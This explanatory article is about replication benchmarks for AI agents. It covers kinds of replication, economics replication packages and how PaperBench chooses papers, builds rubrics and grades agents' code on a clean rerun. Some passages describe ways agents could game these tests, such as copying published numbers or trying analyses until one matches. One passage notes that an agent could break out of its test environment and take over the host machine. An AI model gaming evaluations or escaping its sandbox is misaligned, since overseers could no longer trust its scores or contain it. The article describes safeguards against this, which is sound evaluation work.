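# Replicating published research as a test for AI agents: PaperBench and replication benchmarks in economics and science

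## What replicating a paper means

A replication benchmark tests AI agents by giving them published papers and scoring how closely they reproduce the results. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through many steps without human help. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, uses machine-learning papers. Other benchmarks use papers from economics, the wider social sciences and natural science.

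Researchers use the word "replication" for several different activities. Rerunning an author's program takes an afternoon if all goes well. Gathering new data to test the author's claim can take years, and it answers a different question. A single number from economics illustrates the differences.

### Four ways to check one number

In the second half of the 1970s a US programme, the National Supported Work Demonstration, gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training and work experience. In ten cities its organisers assigned applicants at random either to the programme or to a control group. The economist Robert LaLonde used the data in a 1986 paper, and Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, go back over what he found. His male sample had 722 men, 297 in the programme and 425 in the control group, and the programme raised their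 1978 earnings by about $886. In its simplest form that figure is the coefficient *b* in the regression

earnings = *a* + *b* × (in the programme) + error

where "in the programme" equals 1 for a trainee and 0 for a control. With no other variables, *b* is just the difference between the two groups' average earnings. LaLonde's larger purpose was to see whether economists could have found the same effect without an experiment. He swapped the control group for men from national surveys, adjusted for their age, schooling and so on, and mostly got badly wrong answers.

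The most modest check is *reproduction*, which means running the authors' code on their data to regenerate the published numbers. Nobody can do this for LaLonde's paper, because his code is not available. The data on the men survive only because two researchers, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba, found a machine that could read his tapes. Imbens and Xu's *Tutorial for ‘LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades’* points readers to the full data and code for the modern reanalysis, so that work can be reproduced.

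A match shows that the published numbers came from those files, but it doesn't show that the files are correct. In *The Women of the National Supported Work Demonstration*, Calónico and Smith (2015) found signs that one of the survey comparison groups in LaLonde's data on men contained duplicate records. A perfect rerun would include the duplicates and reproduce the published estimate to the dollar. Vilhuber, Schmutte and colleagues (2023) warn of this problem in *Reinforcing Reproducibility and Replicability*, citing an influential field experiment on dishonesty in which other researchers later reported evidence of fraud. A failed rerun can also mislead, since the cause may just be software that no longer runs.

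*Re-implementation* is more demanding. The replicator writes new code from the paper's description, without the authors' code, and tries to get the same results. Calónico and Smith did this for the women in LaLonde's study, whose data had disappeared along with the code, so they had to start from the raw records. For the women in the experiment, they matched LaLonde's sample sizes exactly and came very close to his estimates. For the survey comparison group, they got 679 women where LaLonde had 595. LaLonde's paper limits the group to women aged 20 to 55 but doesn't make clear in which year the limit applies, and they could not be sure which survey answers he had counted as "retired". They suggest that the gap could come from a later release of the survey data, an error by LaLonde, or an error of their own.

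The findings also changed. With one method and one comparison group, LaLonde's survey-based estimate differed from the experimental one by $1,509; in the rebuilt data the difference was $498. A successful re-implementation is decent evidence that the text describes what the authors did and that no stray bug produced the result. An unsuccessful one has at least three possible explanations, only one of which is a problem with the paper. Re-implementation doesn't test the study's design or the quality of data that both analyses share.

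*New-data replication* tests the claim on data that the original study did not use. Testing the $886 estimate this way would require running a similar programme again, with new applicants and a new random assignment. *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) distinguishes direct replication, which keeps the original design and analysis, from conceptual replication, which tests the same hypothesis in a different way. It also distinguishes replications by whether the new sample comes from the same population, a similar one or a different one. A programme from the 1970s can't be tested again on the same population, because that labour market no longer exists.

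Replications that use new data don't produce exactly the same number as the original, so success needs a looser definition. Dreber and Johannesson recommend two measures: whether the new effect is statistically significant in the same direction, and how large it is relative to the original. In the best-known exercise of this kind, 97 of 100 psychology studies had originally reported a significant result, and 35 of the replications found one in the same direction. In finance, new data can come from later years of the same series instead of a new experiment. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) mentions a project that re-estimated 1,005 published results on data from after the original sample period.

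Success here is the best evidence of the four that the claim holds outside the original sample. It does not show that the original calculation was correct, since a paper's conclusion can be true despite a coding mistake. Failure may mean that the first result was a fluke, that the second study was too small, or that the effect depends on time and place.

The fourth kind, the *robustness check*, uses the original data but makes other defensible choices in the analysis. LaLonde ran seven versions of his regression on the experimental data, and all of them gave an effect of around $886 for men. The choice of sample mattered far more. Dehejia and Wahba kept only the 445 men with information on their 1974 earnings, and estimated an effect of $1,794. The difference need not mean that anyone made a mistake. The men in the smaller sample were poorer and more often out of work before the programme,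 which Imbens and Xu suggest may help explain it. Deciding whether the larger figure contradicts the smaller one or describes different men takes judgement, because rerunning the analysis will not settle it.

Dreber and Johannesson propose a way to put a number on this kind of spread. Take *K* alternative estimates *b*₁ … *b*ₖ, the published estimate *b*₀ and its standard error *s*₀. The robustness ratio is then

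√[ (1/*K*) × Σ(*b*ᵢ − *b*₀)² ] ÷ *s*₀

A ratio of 1 means that the alternatives typically stray from the published figure by one standard error.

A low ratio can still be misleading, because methods that share an assumption can agree even when that assumption is false. Imbens and Xu kept only the respondents in the survey comparison groups who resembled the trainees, and found that a range of modern methods then gave similar answers. But when they applied such methods to earnings from before the training, which the training could not have changed, the results generally undermined the assumption that the two groups were comparable.

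### One word, several meanings

Economists have never agreed on names for these activities. Vilhuber (2020) notes that what one author calls "narrow replication" is "pure replication" to a second and "verification" to a third. Vilhuber and colleagues use the US National Academies' definitions, in which reproducibility means consistent results from the same data and code, and replicability means consistent results across studies that each collected their own data. Re-implementation falls between these definitions and fits neither neatly.

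AI benchmark papers also use "replication" and "reproduction" inconsistently. PaperBench asks agents to write new code from a paper and calls this replication. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer et al., 2026) sets agents much the same kind of task in social science but calls it reproduction. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage et al., 2026) reserves "replication" for work with new data, so it lists PaperBench under reproducibility.

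From here on, "replication task" means any task in which an agent must obtain a published result again. The four narrower terms have the meanings below, even when a benchmark's own label differs.

| Term | Data | Code | Names used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The authors' | The authors' | Computational reproducibility (Dreber and Johannesson); verification; pure or narrow replication |
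| Re-implementation | The authors', or the same source | New, written from the paper | Recreate reproducibility (Dreber and Johannesson); reproduction (Kohler and colleagues); replication (PaperBench) |
| New-data replication | New | The authors' or new | Direct or conceptual replicability (Dreber and Johannesson); replication (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| Robustness check | The authors' | Altered to make other defensible choices | Robustness reproducibility (Dreber and Johannesson) |

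### Replication packages

Three of the four checks require the original data, and reproduction also requires the code. In economics, both usually come in a replication package, which contains the data, code and instructions that authors deposit with a published article.

The February 2026 version of the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires a package to contain the raw data, the programs that turn it into the analysis data, and the programs that produce the results. The package must also include a README file that explains where the data came from, which software versions the code needs, how long it runs, and which program produces each table or figure. If LaLonde had published under such a rule, his data-cleaning code would show the age limit that Calónico and Smith had to guess.

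The policy allows papers to use data that authors are not permitted to share, such as confidential records on people or firms. The authors must still publish the code, document the source, keep the data for at least five years and help others who try to replicate the work. An outsider may therefore be unable to run a package that satisfies every rule. Other economics journals base their policies on the same template, the 16-rule *Data and Code Availability Standard* of December 2022.

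Journals adopted these rules after some embarrassing failures. In 1986, three economists tried to collect data and code for 54 papers from the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* and reproduced the results of only two. The journal's editors now state in its *Journal Index and Archive* that authors have an obligation to provide data and programs where feasible, partly because this gives them a reason to be careful. The *American Economic Review* originally required authors to supply materials only on request, and about half of those asked in one issue did not, according to Litzinger-Drayton (2014) in *Econ Journals Must Demand Data and Code*. In response, Ben Bernanke, then the journal's editor, began requiring authors to submit data and code files to the journal in 2004 (Chang and Li, 2018).

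Requiring files was much easier than getting usable ones. In *Reproducibility in Economics*, Hoynes (2023), a former co-editor of the journal, describes the early system as largely an honour system in which staff confirmed that authors had uploaded something, but the files were often incomplete or badly documented. The association began searching for a data editor in 2017, and Lars Vilhuber took the post in 2018. The data editor's office now checks packages before the journal accepts a paper, and says in *Impacts of AEA Data Editing* that it has written 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts. The office checks whether the package is complete and the results can be reproduced, not whether the analysis was a good idea.

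A machine-learning paper usually comes with a public code repository that its authors maintain. The large conferences encourage authors to release code but generally do not run it before publication. A repository may contain the model but lack the scripts for the comparison methods or the exact settings used to produce a particular table.

Economics code typically analyses a fixed dataset, so a correct rerun should give the same coefficient. Machine-learning code often runs the experiment itself by training a system and measuring its performance. Rerunning it can take a great deal of computing time and produces new measurements, which vary slightly with the random starting point and the hardware. A replicator therefore has to decide how close the new results must be to the published ones, and often whether a smaller experiment is enough.

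### The parts of an agent benchmark

To turn any of this into a test, a benchmark's designers have to decide several things, starting with the task, meaning what the agent receives and what it must hand in. Kohler and colleagues use a language model to extract a description of the methods from each paper, and blank out every number in its results tables. The agent gets the description, the empty tables and the original data, and must write a program that fills in each table. For LaLonde's paper, it would get the 722 records, a paragraph on the regression, and an empty cell in place of the $886.

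The environment is the computer the agent works on, including its files, software, time limit and internet access. Kohler and colleagues confine each agent to an isolated workspace, forbid it to fetch the original paper or package from the web, and audit the logs for violations. These precautions matter for a result this famous, from a paper with more than 3,000 citations. Isolation does not help if the answer was already in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination.

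An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program around the model. The scaffold supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory, and determines, for instance, what happens after a command fails. A benchmark score always measures the two together. Kohler and colleagues ran one model, GPT-5.4, in three scaffolds and treated each pairing as a separate agent.

The scoring rule compares the agent's submission with the ground truth, the answer the benchmark treats as correct. Kohler and colleagues grade each number by its distance from the published one. A number within 2 percent earns an A, one up to 20 percent off earns a B, and the grades continue down to an E for a miss of 60 percent or more or a wrong sign, and an F for no answer. An agent that returned $870 for LaLonde's coefficient would earn an A. An agent that used Dehejia and Wahba's smaller sample, as much of the later literature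 does, would return $1,794 and earn an E, even if all its code were correct. When the output is harder to compare than a number, a person or another language model has to judge whether it meets the requirements.

Most benchmarks also involve a comparison with people, but the kind of comparison varies. All 48 papers that Kohler and colleagues use had already passed a check by human reproducers who had the original code. This shows that the published numbers are attainable, but not how well a person would do on the agent's harder task of writing the code from scratch. In ReplicatorBench, the ground truth is a set of reports by human teams who tested each claim on new data, so an agent scores well by agreeing with them. To learn whether an agent is better or worse than a researcher, designers have to recruit researchers and give them the same task, materials and time.

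## The case for replication tasks

Replication benchmarks take far more work to build than quizzes with known answers. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) report spending several weeks on each of the 20 papers in *PaperBench* just to write down what would count as replicating it.

The argument for using replication tasks, despite the effort they take, has six premises. Replicating a paper is real professional work, and it takes an expert days. Graders can check an attempt against the published result and score partial progress towards it. New papers keep appearing, so the test can stay current. An agent that can replicate papers is also useful to science.

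### What a funder wanted in 2023

Several of these premises are responses to complaints about earlier AI tests. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now known as Coefficient Giving, set out those complaints in November 2023, when it offered $300,000 to $3 million per project for new benchmarks for AI agents. In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, Cotra (2023) wrote that some experts predicted AI systems would outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within decades, while others thought the models were overrated and expected a modest effect.

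Even a perfect score on existing benchmarks could not show how close an AI agent was to doing a professional's job. Most of these benchmarks posed self-contained questions to a chatbot, and the few that tested agents mostly used games or small tasks, such as finding a simple fact on the web.

One of Open Philanthropy's three main criteria for a new benchmark was *construct validity*, meaning that a test measures what it claims to measure. A life-satisfaction survey lacks construct validity if unhappy people give cheerful answers to look good. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much agents would soon affect the real world, so it preferred tasks from real professions over games.

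It also called for *consequential tasks*, meaning that an agent able to do the hardest ones would matter for the economy or for safety. Its extreme example was Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars. The working standard was lower, requiring at least one task that takes a typical expert a few hours or more.

The remaining criterion was a *continuous scale*, on which scores rise gradually as agents improve. Scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from under 10% to over 50%, which gives policymakers little warning. In return, Open Philanthropy would accept tests that were slow, expensive, hard to grade objectively and limited to ten or twenty tasks, and replication tasks have most of these drawbacks.

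### Replication against the three criteria

Replication has good construct validity as a test, with one reservation. Researchers often rebuild each other's methods to compare a new method with an old one or to check a surprising claim. Replication also involves the ordinary difficulties of technical work, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, wanted in its tasks. By early 2024 METR was offering money for agent tasks, and its examples included "Replicate ML paper (or subsection)". It wanted the difficulty to come from broken software environments, messy data and the need to keep track of information, more than from one clever puzzle. It also listed checking why your own results don't match a paper's as an example of a natural task.

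The reservation is that PaperBench tests a professional skill under rules that working researchers don't face. It bars agents from using the authors' code, even when it is online, because Starace and colleagues want to know whether an agent can build the experiments from scratch. A researcher with the same job would normally start by downloading the code. In its guidance, METR warned against restrictions that an agent would not meet in real life.

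It is easier to establish how long the work takes. METR asked for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some that would take over 20. Starace and colleagues estimate that a PaperBench replication takes several days or more, and their own trial supports this. They recruited people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs, and after 48 hours of work the best attempts at three of the papers earned 41.4% of the available credit. These attempts were re-implementations, and reproduction can be much quicker, so not every replication task is long.

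A task can take a long time without being consequential. Machine-learning papers mattered to Open Philanthropy because it wanted warning of agents that could hugely accelerate technological research, especially AI research. Replicating a 1986 labour-economics paper also takes a long time, but is only indirectly relevant to that concern.

The funder has since raised its standard. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the 2025 successor to the first request, calls for tasks that challenge world-class experts and take days or more, because models were already scoring near the top of some existing tests. It also lists AI research and development first among the capabilities to measure, partly as an early indicator for other sciences. PaperBench's tasks are long enough to meet the new standard, but it is less clear whether they would be difficult for a world-class researcher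 or only time-consuming.

Replication suits a continuous scale because a paper contains many results, each requiring several steps. Graders can give credit for correct code that never ran, or for an experiment that ran but gave the wrong answer. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best configuration earned a partial score of 59.08% but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98%). There were 71 tasks that no configuration fully reproduced, so an all-or-nothing test would have recorded only failures on about three-quarters of the benchmark.

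That gap should also make readers careful with partial scores. A score of 59% does not mean that an agent replicated 59% of the papers. Wu and colleagues found that agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but were weakest at validating the results. The early steps are informative for someone tracking AI progress, but an attempt that stops before comparing its results with the paper's is of little use to a journal editor who wants to know whether the paper's claim holds.

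### A known answer and a supply of new papers

Original research is hard to grade because nobody knows the answer yet. In August 2024, Sakana AI released an "AI Scientist" that it promoted as the first comprehensive system for fully automatic discovery. The company had no human reviewers assess the papers the system produced, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether they were any good. AI as Normal Technology's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* makes this criticism while introducing CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents get a paper's code and data and must reproduce its findings.

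A published paper gives graders a reference for judging an agent's work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, reduces the checks in replication benchmarks to whether the attempt satisfies a rubric, whether its output matches the published result, and whether its code runs. These are all easier to judge than whether the agent did science, though a match is only as reliable as the published result.

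The supply of new papers is a weaker safeguard against contamination than it seems. METR wanted tasks whose solutions had never been public, and told contributors not to post them online. Published papers can't meet that condition, so a benchmark has to keep switching to papers that appeared after a model's training data was collected. Starace and colleagues used papers from a 2024 conference and thought that the models of early 2025 were probably unaffected, but they warned that later models might have absorbed the solutions. Those papers are now more than two years old. Replacements are plentiful, but each one needs weeks of expert work before it can serve as a PaperBench task.

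Open Philanthropy found the overall case strong enough to fund such work. It awarded $25 million through the 2023 request, and at least two of the grants supported replication. In July 2024 it recommended $1.7 million over two years for the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, to build a benchmark of how well language models evaluate, replicate and conduct research. It also recommended $622,167 for a University of Oxford project, led by Jakob Foerster, on replicating papers in computational science and engineering.

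### Measuring autonomy

Designers have built replication benchmarks for two quite different purposes. Starace and colleagues built PaperBench to measure how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. They offer it as a measure for three company policies that tie safety precautions to what a company's models can do: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

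The shared concern is that agents capable of machine-learning research could help build more capable agents faster than people can check the results. OpenAI tracks "AI Self-improvement" as a source of severe risk in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. It commits not to deploy models that cross its risk thresholds until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the danger.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels for machine-learning research. When a model reaches one, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is safe, and protect the model's weights from theft. A benchmark score is only one piece of evidence in such a decision, and the company acknowledges that its assessments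 often involve subjective analysis.

The policies and the tests that inform them change quickly. Anthropic lists version 2.0 of its policy as taking effect in October 2024. It had revised the policy seven more times by July 2026, when the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists five evaluations of AI self-improvement, and PaperBench is not among them. In one, the model has to diagnose 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. In the other four, it has to write faster low-level code for the company's hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing model through further training, and compete in data-science contests. OpenAI says it wanted realistic, end-to-end tasks, and that some of its older tests had scores near the maximum or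 contained unsolvable problems, but it doesn't name PaperBench as one of them.

The new tests resemble the old one in asking for long stretches of technical work. But most of them reward an agent for improving on a starting point. In the small-model test, for example, the score is the fraction by which the agent cuts the training time:

score = (*t*₀ − *t*₁) ÷ *t*₀

Here *t*₀ is the original time, *t*₁ is the agent's time, and the score cannot fall below zero. The best human solution scores 72.38%, and an agent may beat it. In a replication task, an agent that improves on the published method gets no extra credit.

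### Checking papers

The CORE-Bench team doubts that AI can automate science as a whole in the near term, and would rather see it do well-defined routine tasks. If agents could reliably rerun published analyses, researchers could set up comparison methods faster, reviewers could spot flaws more easily, and journals could verify results before and after publication. The team estimates that experts collectively spend millions of hours a year on computational reproducibility. Even experts often fail at it. In a 2022 reproducibility challenge for machine learning, over a third of the papers could not be reproduced even with the code and data.

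What counts as a fair test depends on its purpose. METR was trying to measure general ability, so it wanted tasks that don't need a specialised scaffold. The CORE-Bench team was willing to spend a few days adapting a general-purpose agent to the benchmark, and argued that for economic impact generality "might be a red herring". A journal that needs its papers checked, for example, doesn't need the tool to do anything else.

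In *From Open Science to AI*, the Center for Open Science says it wants evidence of what AI tools contribute to scientific credibility, and it expects its benchmarks to serve AI safety as well. Its central test is replication with new data, because the agent must then deal with a result that nobody has yet observed.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor, gave an informal example of the practical case for replication tasks in *Real AI Agents and Real Work* (One Useful Thing, 2025). He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a new Anthropic model, the text of a sophisticated economics paper and its replication data. With little further instruction, he asked it to replicate the findings and then to include the more complex statistics. The model read the paper, sorted through the files, translated the statistical code from Stata into Python, worked through the findings and reported success. Mollick spot-checked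 the results and had a second model, GPT-5 Pro, repeat the work, and found no problems. He writes that the job would have taken many hours by hand.

This was mostly reproduction, with some new code. The agent had the original data and a program to translate, and a faithful translation would carry over any mistakes in that program. Mollick got similarly good results on several other papers, but he could not do this for some because the files were too large or the archive had problems. He reports no error rate, and he lists benchmarking for accuracy among the remaining barriers. A second model may also miss the same things as the first. Still, checking a paper this way took a person a few minutes of attention, which would make it possible to check papers that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

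### Objections

Replication and discovery are different tasks. A replicator starts with a question that someone else chose, a method that someone else designed and good reason to think the method works. A discoverer has none of these, and also has to decide when to give up on an idea. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, the Center for Open Science separates the roles of replicator, peer reviewer and discovery scientist, and plans different benchmarks for each.

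Starace and colleagues reply only that a model with a high PaperBench score would have a "non-trivial capacity" for open-ended machine-learning research. That seems right for building and running experiments, which is a large part of research, but a high score is much weaker evidence of the ability to choose which experiments to run. Low scores are easier to interpret, since an agent that can't carry out an experiment with a written description is unlikely to manage one without. Coefficient Giving wants evaluations that can "rule in" a danger, so that a strong result is compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. A high replication score would need support from tests of original work to meet that standard, which limits the benchmark's use in safety policy.

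Because the paper contains the results, an agent could copy a published number into its output and claim to have computed it. Starace and colleagues guard against this by rerunning the submitted code on a fresh machine. Kohler and colleagues use blanked-out tables, so there is nothing to copy.

An agent that can see the published result can try one defensible analysis after another until it gets a match, and this is hard to prevent. The risk is greatest in work like LaLonde's, where changing the sample takes one line of code and can double the estimate. Seeing the result helps less in machine learning, because an agent can know a method's reported accuracy without knowing how to write the program that achieves it. Hiding the results helps in both cases but makes the task less realistic, because human replicators can see the published number and often discover a problem when their own doesn't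 match it.

**The published result may be wrong.** Calónico and Smith's count of women in the survey group differed from LaLonde's and may have been better, but a grader who treated LaLonde's count as the truth would mark them down. PaperBench had help from the papers' authors, who can explain what they did but can't guarantee that they did it correctly. Starace and colleagues found that the authors' own code was often incomplete or buggy.

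How much errors in the answer key matter depends on what the test is for. In a comparison of agents' technical skill, a few wrong answers add noise, which designers can reduce by choosing papers that people have already checked. That precaution doesn't suit a test of tools for checking papers, because if every paper is sound, an agent that always reports success gets full marks. Nguyen and colleagues make this criticism of earlier benchmarks, and their own includes claims that human teams had failed to replicate. SPOT, another benchmark in the *Autonomous Research Agents* survey, asks agents to find real errors in published papers instead of replicating them.

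**Good benchmarks may speed up dangerous capabilities.** A benchmark gives developers a target, and impressive scores can attract investment. Starace and colleagues hope that automated research will help with AI safety, but they warn that models able to improve the latest techniques could advance faster than anyone can assess them. They released their code anyway so that others could measure this capability.

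Open Philanthropy also concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. Its webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, list the benefits as better governance and agreement about what models can do, and suggest keeping some benchmarks private. Before launching the request for proposals, Ajeya Cotra, its main author, asked 47 people who worked on extreme risks from AI what they thought of the plan. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, and one leaned negative. This is only partly reassuring, because Cotra had chosen the recipients, worked for a major funder of their field and did not make the survey anonymous.

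One of the four undecided respondents doubted that the information would do much good, writing that evaluations could create a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do when one revealed a dangerous capability. The dispute depends largely on whether anyone would act on the results, since measuring a danger justifies some acceleration only if someone does. Companies commit to act in their safety frameworks, but each company writes its own framework and can change it.

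## How PaperBench turns a paper into a score

Starace and colleagues wrote a rubric for each of PaperBench's 20 papers, detailing what a full replication has to achieve. An agent reads the paper and writes code to repeat its experiments. The researchers then run that code on a fresh machine, and a judge compares the code and its output with the rubric. The score is a percentage whose meaning depends on the researchers' choices at each step, starting with which papers to include.

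### Choosing the papers

The papers come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which accepted more than 2,600 papers to its main programme, or 27.5% of submissions, according to ICML (2024). Starace and colleagues considered only the Orals, which the organisers picked for talks, and the Spotlights, which also ranked above ordinary papers. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* counts 144 Orals and 191 Spotlights, for a total of 335 candidates, or about one in eight accepted papers.

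The researchers then applied eight filters, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for the first pass. One filter required at least one contribution to be a substantial experiment that takes real engineering to repeat, which ruled out position papers and pure theory. Another excluded papers that mainly introduced a software library, because they need a different kind of replication.

Starace and colleagues used other filters to keep replication feasible. They excluded papers that train a model across several machines, so that a replicator would need only one. They also excluded papers that collect data from people, since a replicator would have to recruit new participants, and papers that depend on closed models such as GPT-4. They allowed other dependencies that were hard to obtain or changed often only if a replicator could replace or drop them without undermining the rest of the work.

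The rule on closed models can't have been absolute, because one of the 20 papers, *BBox-Adapter*, is about adapting language models whose inner workings are hidden from the user. Starace and colleagues also gave agents an OpenAI account with $1,000 of credit for papers that needed it.

Each paper also had to contain enough detail to rebuild its experiments from the text. Many papers would fail this test. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which introduces another replication benchmark, notes that the researcher Edward Raff reproduced only 162 of 255 papers without their authors' code.

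Each rubric required an author's help, so the last filter excluded papers if 75% or more of their authors had affiliations that made this unlikely. Starace and colleagues mention commercial labs and certain countries but don't name any. They then picked at random from the remaining papers, checked them for problems GPT-4o had missed, and wrote to the authors. Of the 42 they approached, 20 agreed. The final set has 12 Spotlights and 8 Orals, covering 12 of the conference's topics.

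### What the filters leave out

Excluding theory papers leaves out little AI research. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and found that only 6% of the 2024 papers were purely theoretical. Of the empirical papers from that year, 9% relied on closed datasets. In a sample of 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another large conference, Salunkhe and colleagues found that 5% had no experiments and a further 5% depended on materials that outsiders could not get.

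Starace and colleagues don't report how many papers each filter removed, so the effect of the hardware and cooperation filters is harder to judge. These filters probably matter more, because PaperBench is meant to measure progress towards automated AI research. Companies train their most capable models on many machines, but the experiments in every PaperBench paper fit on one. A paper written entirely inside a leading company was also unlikely to pass the filters. Paper Copilot counted 580 Google authors at the conference, more than from any university. If Google was among the labs Starace and colleagues had in mind, they lost many papers from the conference's largest contributor.

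Requiring an author's consent may also have biased the sample, since authors seem more likely to agree if they are confident in their results or still remember how they got them. All of this suggests that PaperBench's papers are easier to replicate than typical machine-learning papers, and much easier than the research that most worries safety teams. An agent's score is evidence of how well it can replicate well-documented experiments of modest size.

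### Writing the rubric

A PaperBench rubric is a tree of requirements. The root requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The rubric's writers keep dividing this into narrower requirements until an expert who knows the paper could check each of the final ones, called leaves, in less than 15 minutes. The judge marks each leaf as a pass or a fail. It only has to look at the leaves, because a requirement is met if everything under it passes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total.

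One of the papers introduces functional reward encodings, a method for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying to maximise a numerical reward. One path through the paper's rubric narrows from the whole paper to the methods, the model, one of the model's networks and finally a single leaf. To pass that leaf, the agent's code must sort each reward into one of 32 bins by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down.

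Even a leaf this precise requires some interpretation. If the bins start at 0, a reward of exactly 1 would come out as 32, which is a thirty-third value. A careful programmer would cap it at 31, and the judge would have to decide whether the capped version still meets the requirement.

Two research engineers draft each rubric, which then goes through several rounds of internal review. One of the paper's authors then checks it under a formal agreement, often over several more rounds. If the author clarifies something the paper left vague, the explanation goes into an addendum that the agent also receives. The process takes many tens of hours per paper. Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the quality they wanted. The language models of early 2025 were good at summarising papers but could not produce a reliable rubric from start to finish.

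The tasks in PAPERBENCHX, Wu and colleagues' benchmark for other sciences, are narrower and so took less work, about ten expert hours each. Each task covers one key claim, and the median rubric has 38 items. An expert also built a private solution to each task and ran it on a clean machine, which showed that the task was possible with the software and computing power provided, a precaution that Starace and colleagues do not report. The experts then scored good, partial and invalid attempts to see whether the rubric distinguished between them.

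In PaperBench, an author's approval is good evidence that a rubric describes the paper correctly, but it doesn't show that anyone could pass every leaf on the hardware PaperBench uses. Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' code to earn full marks. A score of 100% is therefore a theoretical maximum, and nobody has shown that it can be reached for any of the 20 papers.

### What the agent receives and hands in

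The agent receives the paper in two file formats, along with the addendum and a set of instructions. In the original tests, it had up to 12 hours and worked on a computer with one Nvidia A10, a mid-range graphics processor (GPU). PaperBench sets no limit on time or computing power, though Starace and colleagues ask developers to report what they used. Published scores may therefore come from very different amounts of computing.

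Starace and colleagues withhold the rubric from the agent so that it can't write code to satisfy the checklist and has to work out from the paper what needs replicating. They tell it that experiments that appear only in an appendix don't count, but that it is responsible for details in an appendix if an experiment in the main text depends on them. They also tell it that results need to follow the paper's general trends within a reasonable margin, and that more important contributions earn more credit. The agent has to guess which contributions the rubric's writers considered important, much as a human replicator would have to decide what a paper's main point is.

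Agents can use the internet, but not the authors' code or anyone else's replication of the paper. Each paper comes with a list of banned sites, and a separate monitor searches the agent's logs for them. Starace and colleagues ban the original code partly because CORE-Bench already tested whether agents could run existing research code.

The agent submits a folder of code, which must include a script named `reproduce.sh` that runs everything needed to regenerate the results. The folder can be at most one gigabyte, a limit meant to keep out files such as large trained models. If a result depends on a model like that, the script has to train it again.

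### The clean rerun

When the agent has finished, PaperBench copies its folder to a new virtual machine with the same type of GPU and runs `reproduce.sh`. The script may create tables, plots and other files, and PaperBench saves a log of everything it prints. When the judge checks a result, it looks only at data files that changed after the script started. A table the agent filled in by hand during its attempt therefore earns no credit unless the script produces it again.

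The rerun also catches ordinary mistakes. Researchers' code often works on their own computers only because it relies on a package they installed months ago or a file they forgot to include. The same code fails on a fresh machine, as it would for a colleague who downloaded it.

Agents were told that their script could run for up to seven days. Starace and colleagues actually stopped scripts after 12 hours, but none needed that long, and the average was 5.5 minutes. Few machine-learning papers have experiments that would finish that quickly, so most of the scripts probably ran only a small part of the work.

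PaperBench lets scripts go online during the clean rerun, and the sample script it gives agents begins by downloading Python. In principle, a script could also download a finished result. Wu and colleagues prevent this by cutting off outgoing network access during the rerun, though their agents start with the necessary software already installed.

Inspect Evals, the UK government's collection of AI tests, includes an unfinished adaptation of PaperBench (Starace et al.). Like the original, it scores each submission in a fresh environment. The original also let agents start their own isolated environments to test the script before submitting it. The adaptation's developers removed this feature because they realised an agent could use the same access to break out and control the host computer.

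### Three types of leaf

PaperBench's instructions illustrate the grading with a toy paper whose only finding is that the word "strawberry" contains three *r*s. A replicator has to write a program that counts the *r*s, have `reproduce.sh` run it, and get the answer 3. These requirements correspond to the three types of leaf, Code Development, Execution and Result Match.

The real examples appear to come from the rubric for *What Will My Model Forget?*. When developers train a language model further to correct an error, it may start to fail on other questions it used to get right. The paper tries to forecast which ones. One of its methods uses a "frequency prior", based on how often the model has forgotten each example before.

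- **Code Development:** the agent has written code that runs a particular language model on a set of test questions, marks its answers, and uses them to create the datasets for the forecasting experiment.
- **Execution:** the script has run the forecasting method without the frequency prior, on every combination of model, dataset and training method in one of the paper's tables, and has recorded the F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms).
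- **Result Match:** the recorded scores show that removing the frequency prior lowers the average F1 score in every setup.

The Result Match leaf requires a pattern rather than a specific score. This suits machine learning, where results vary slightly from run to run, and is more lenient than Kohler and colleagues' numerical grades.

The judge sees different files for each type of leaf.

| Files | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
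|---|---|---|---|
| README and other documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| `reproduce.sh` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of the rerun | No | Yes | Yes |
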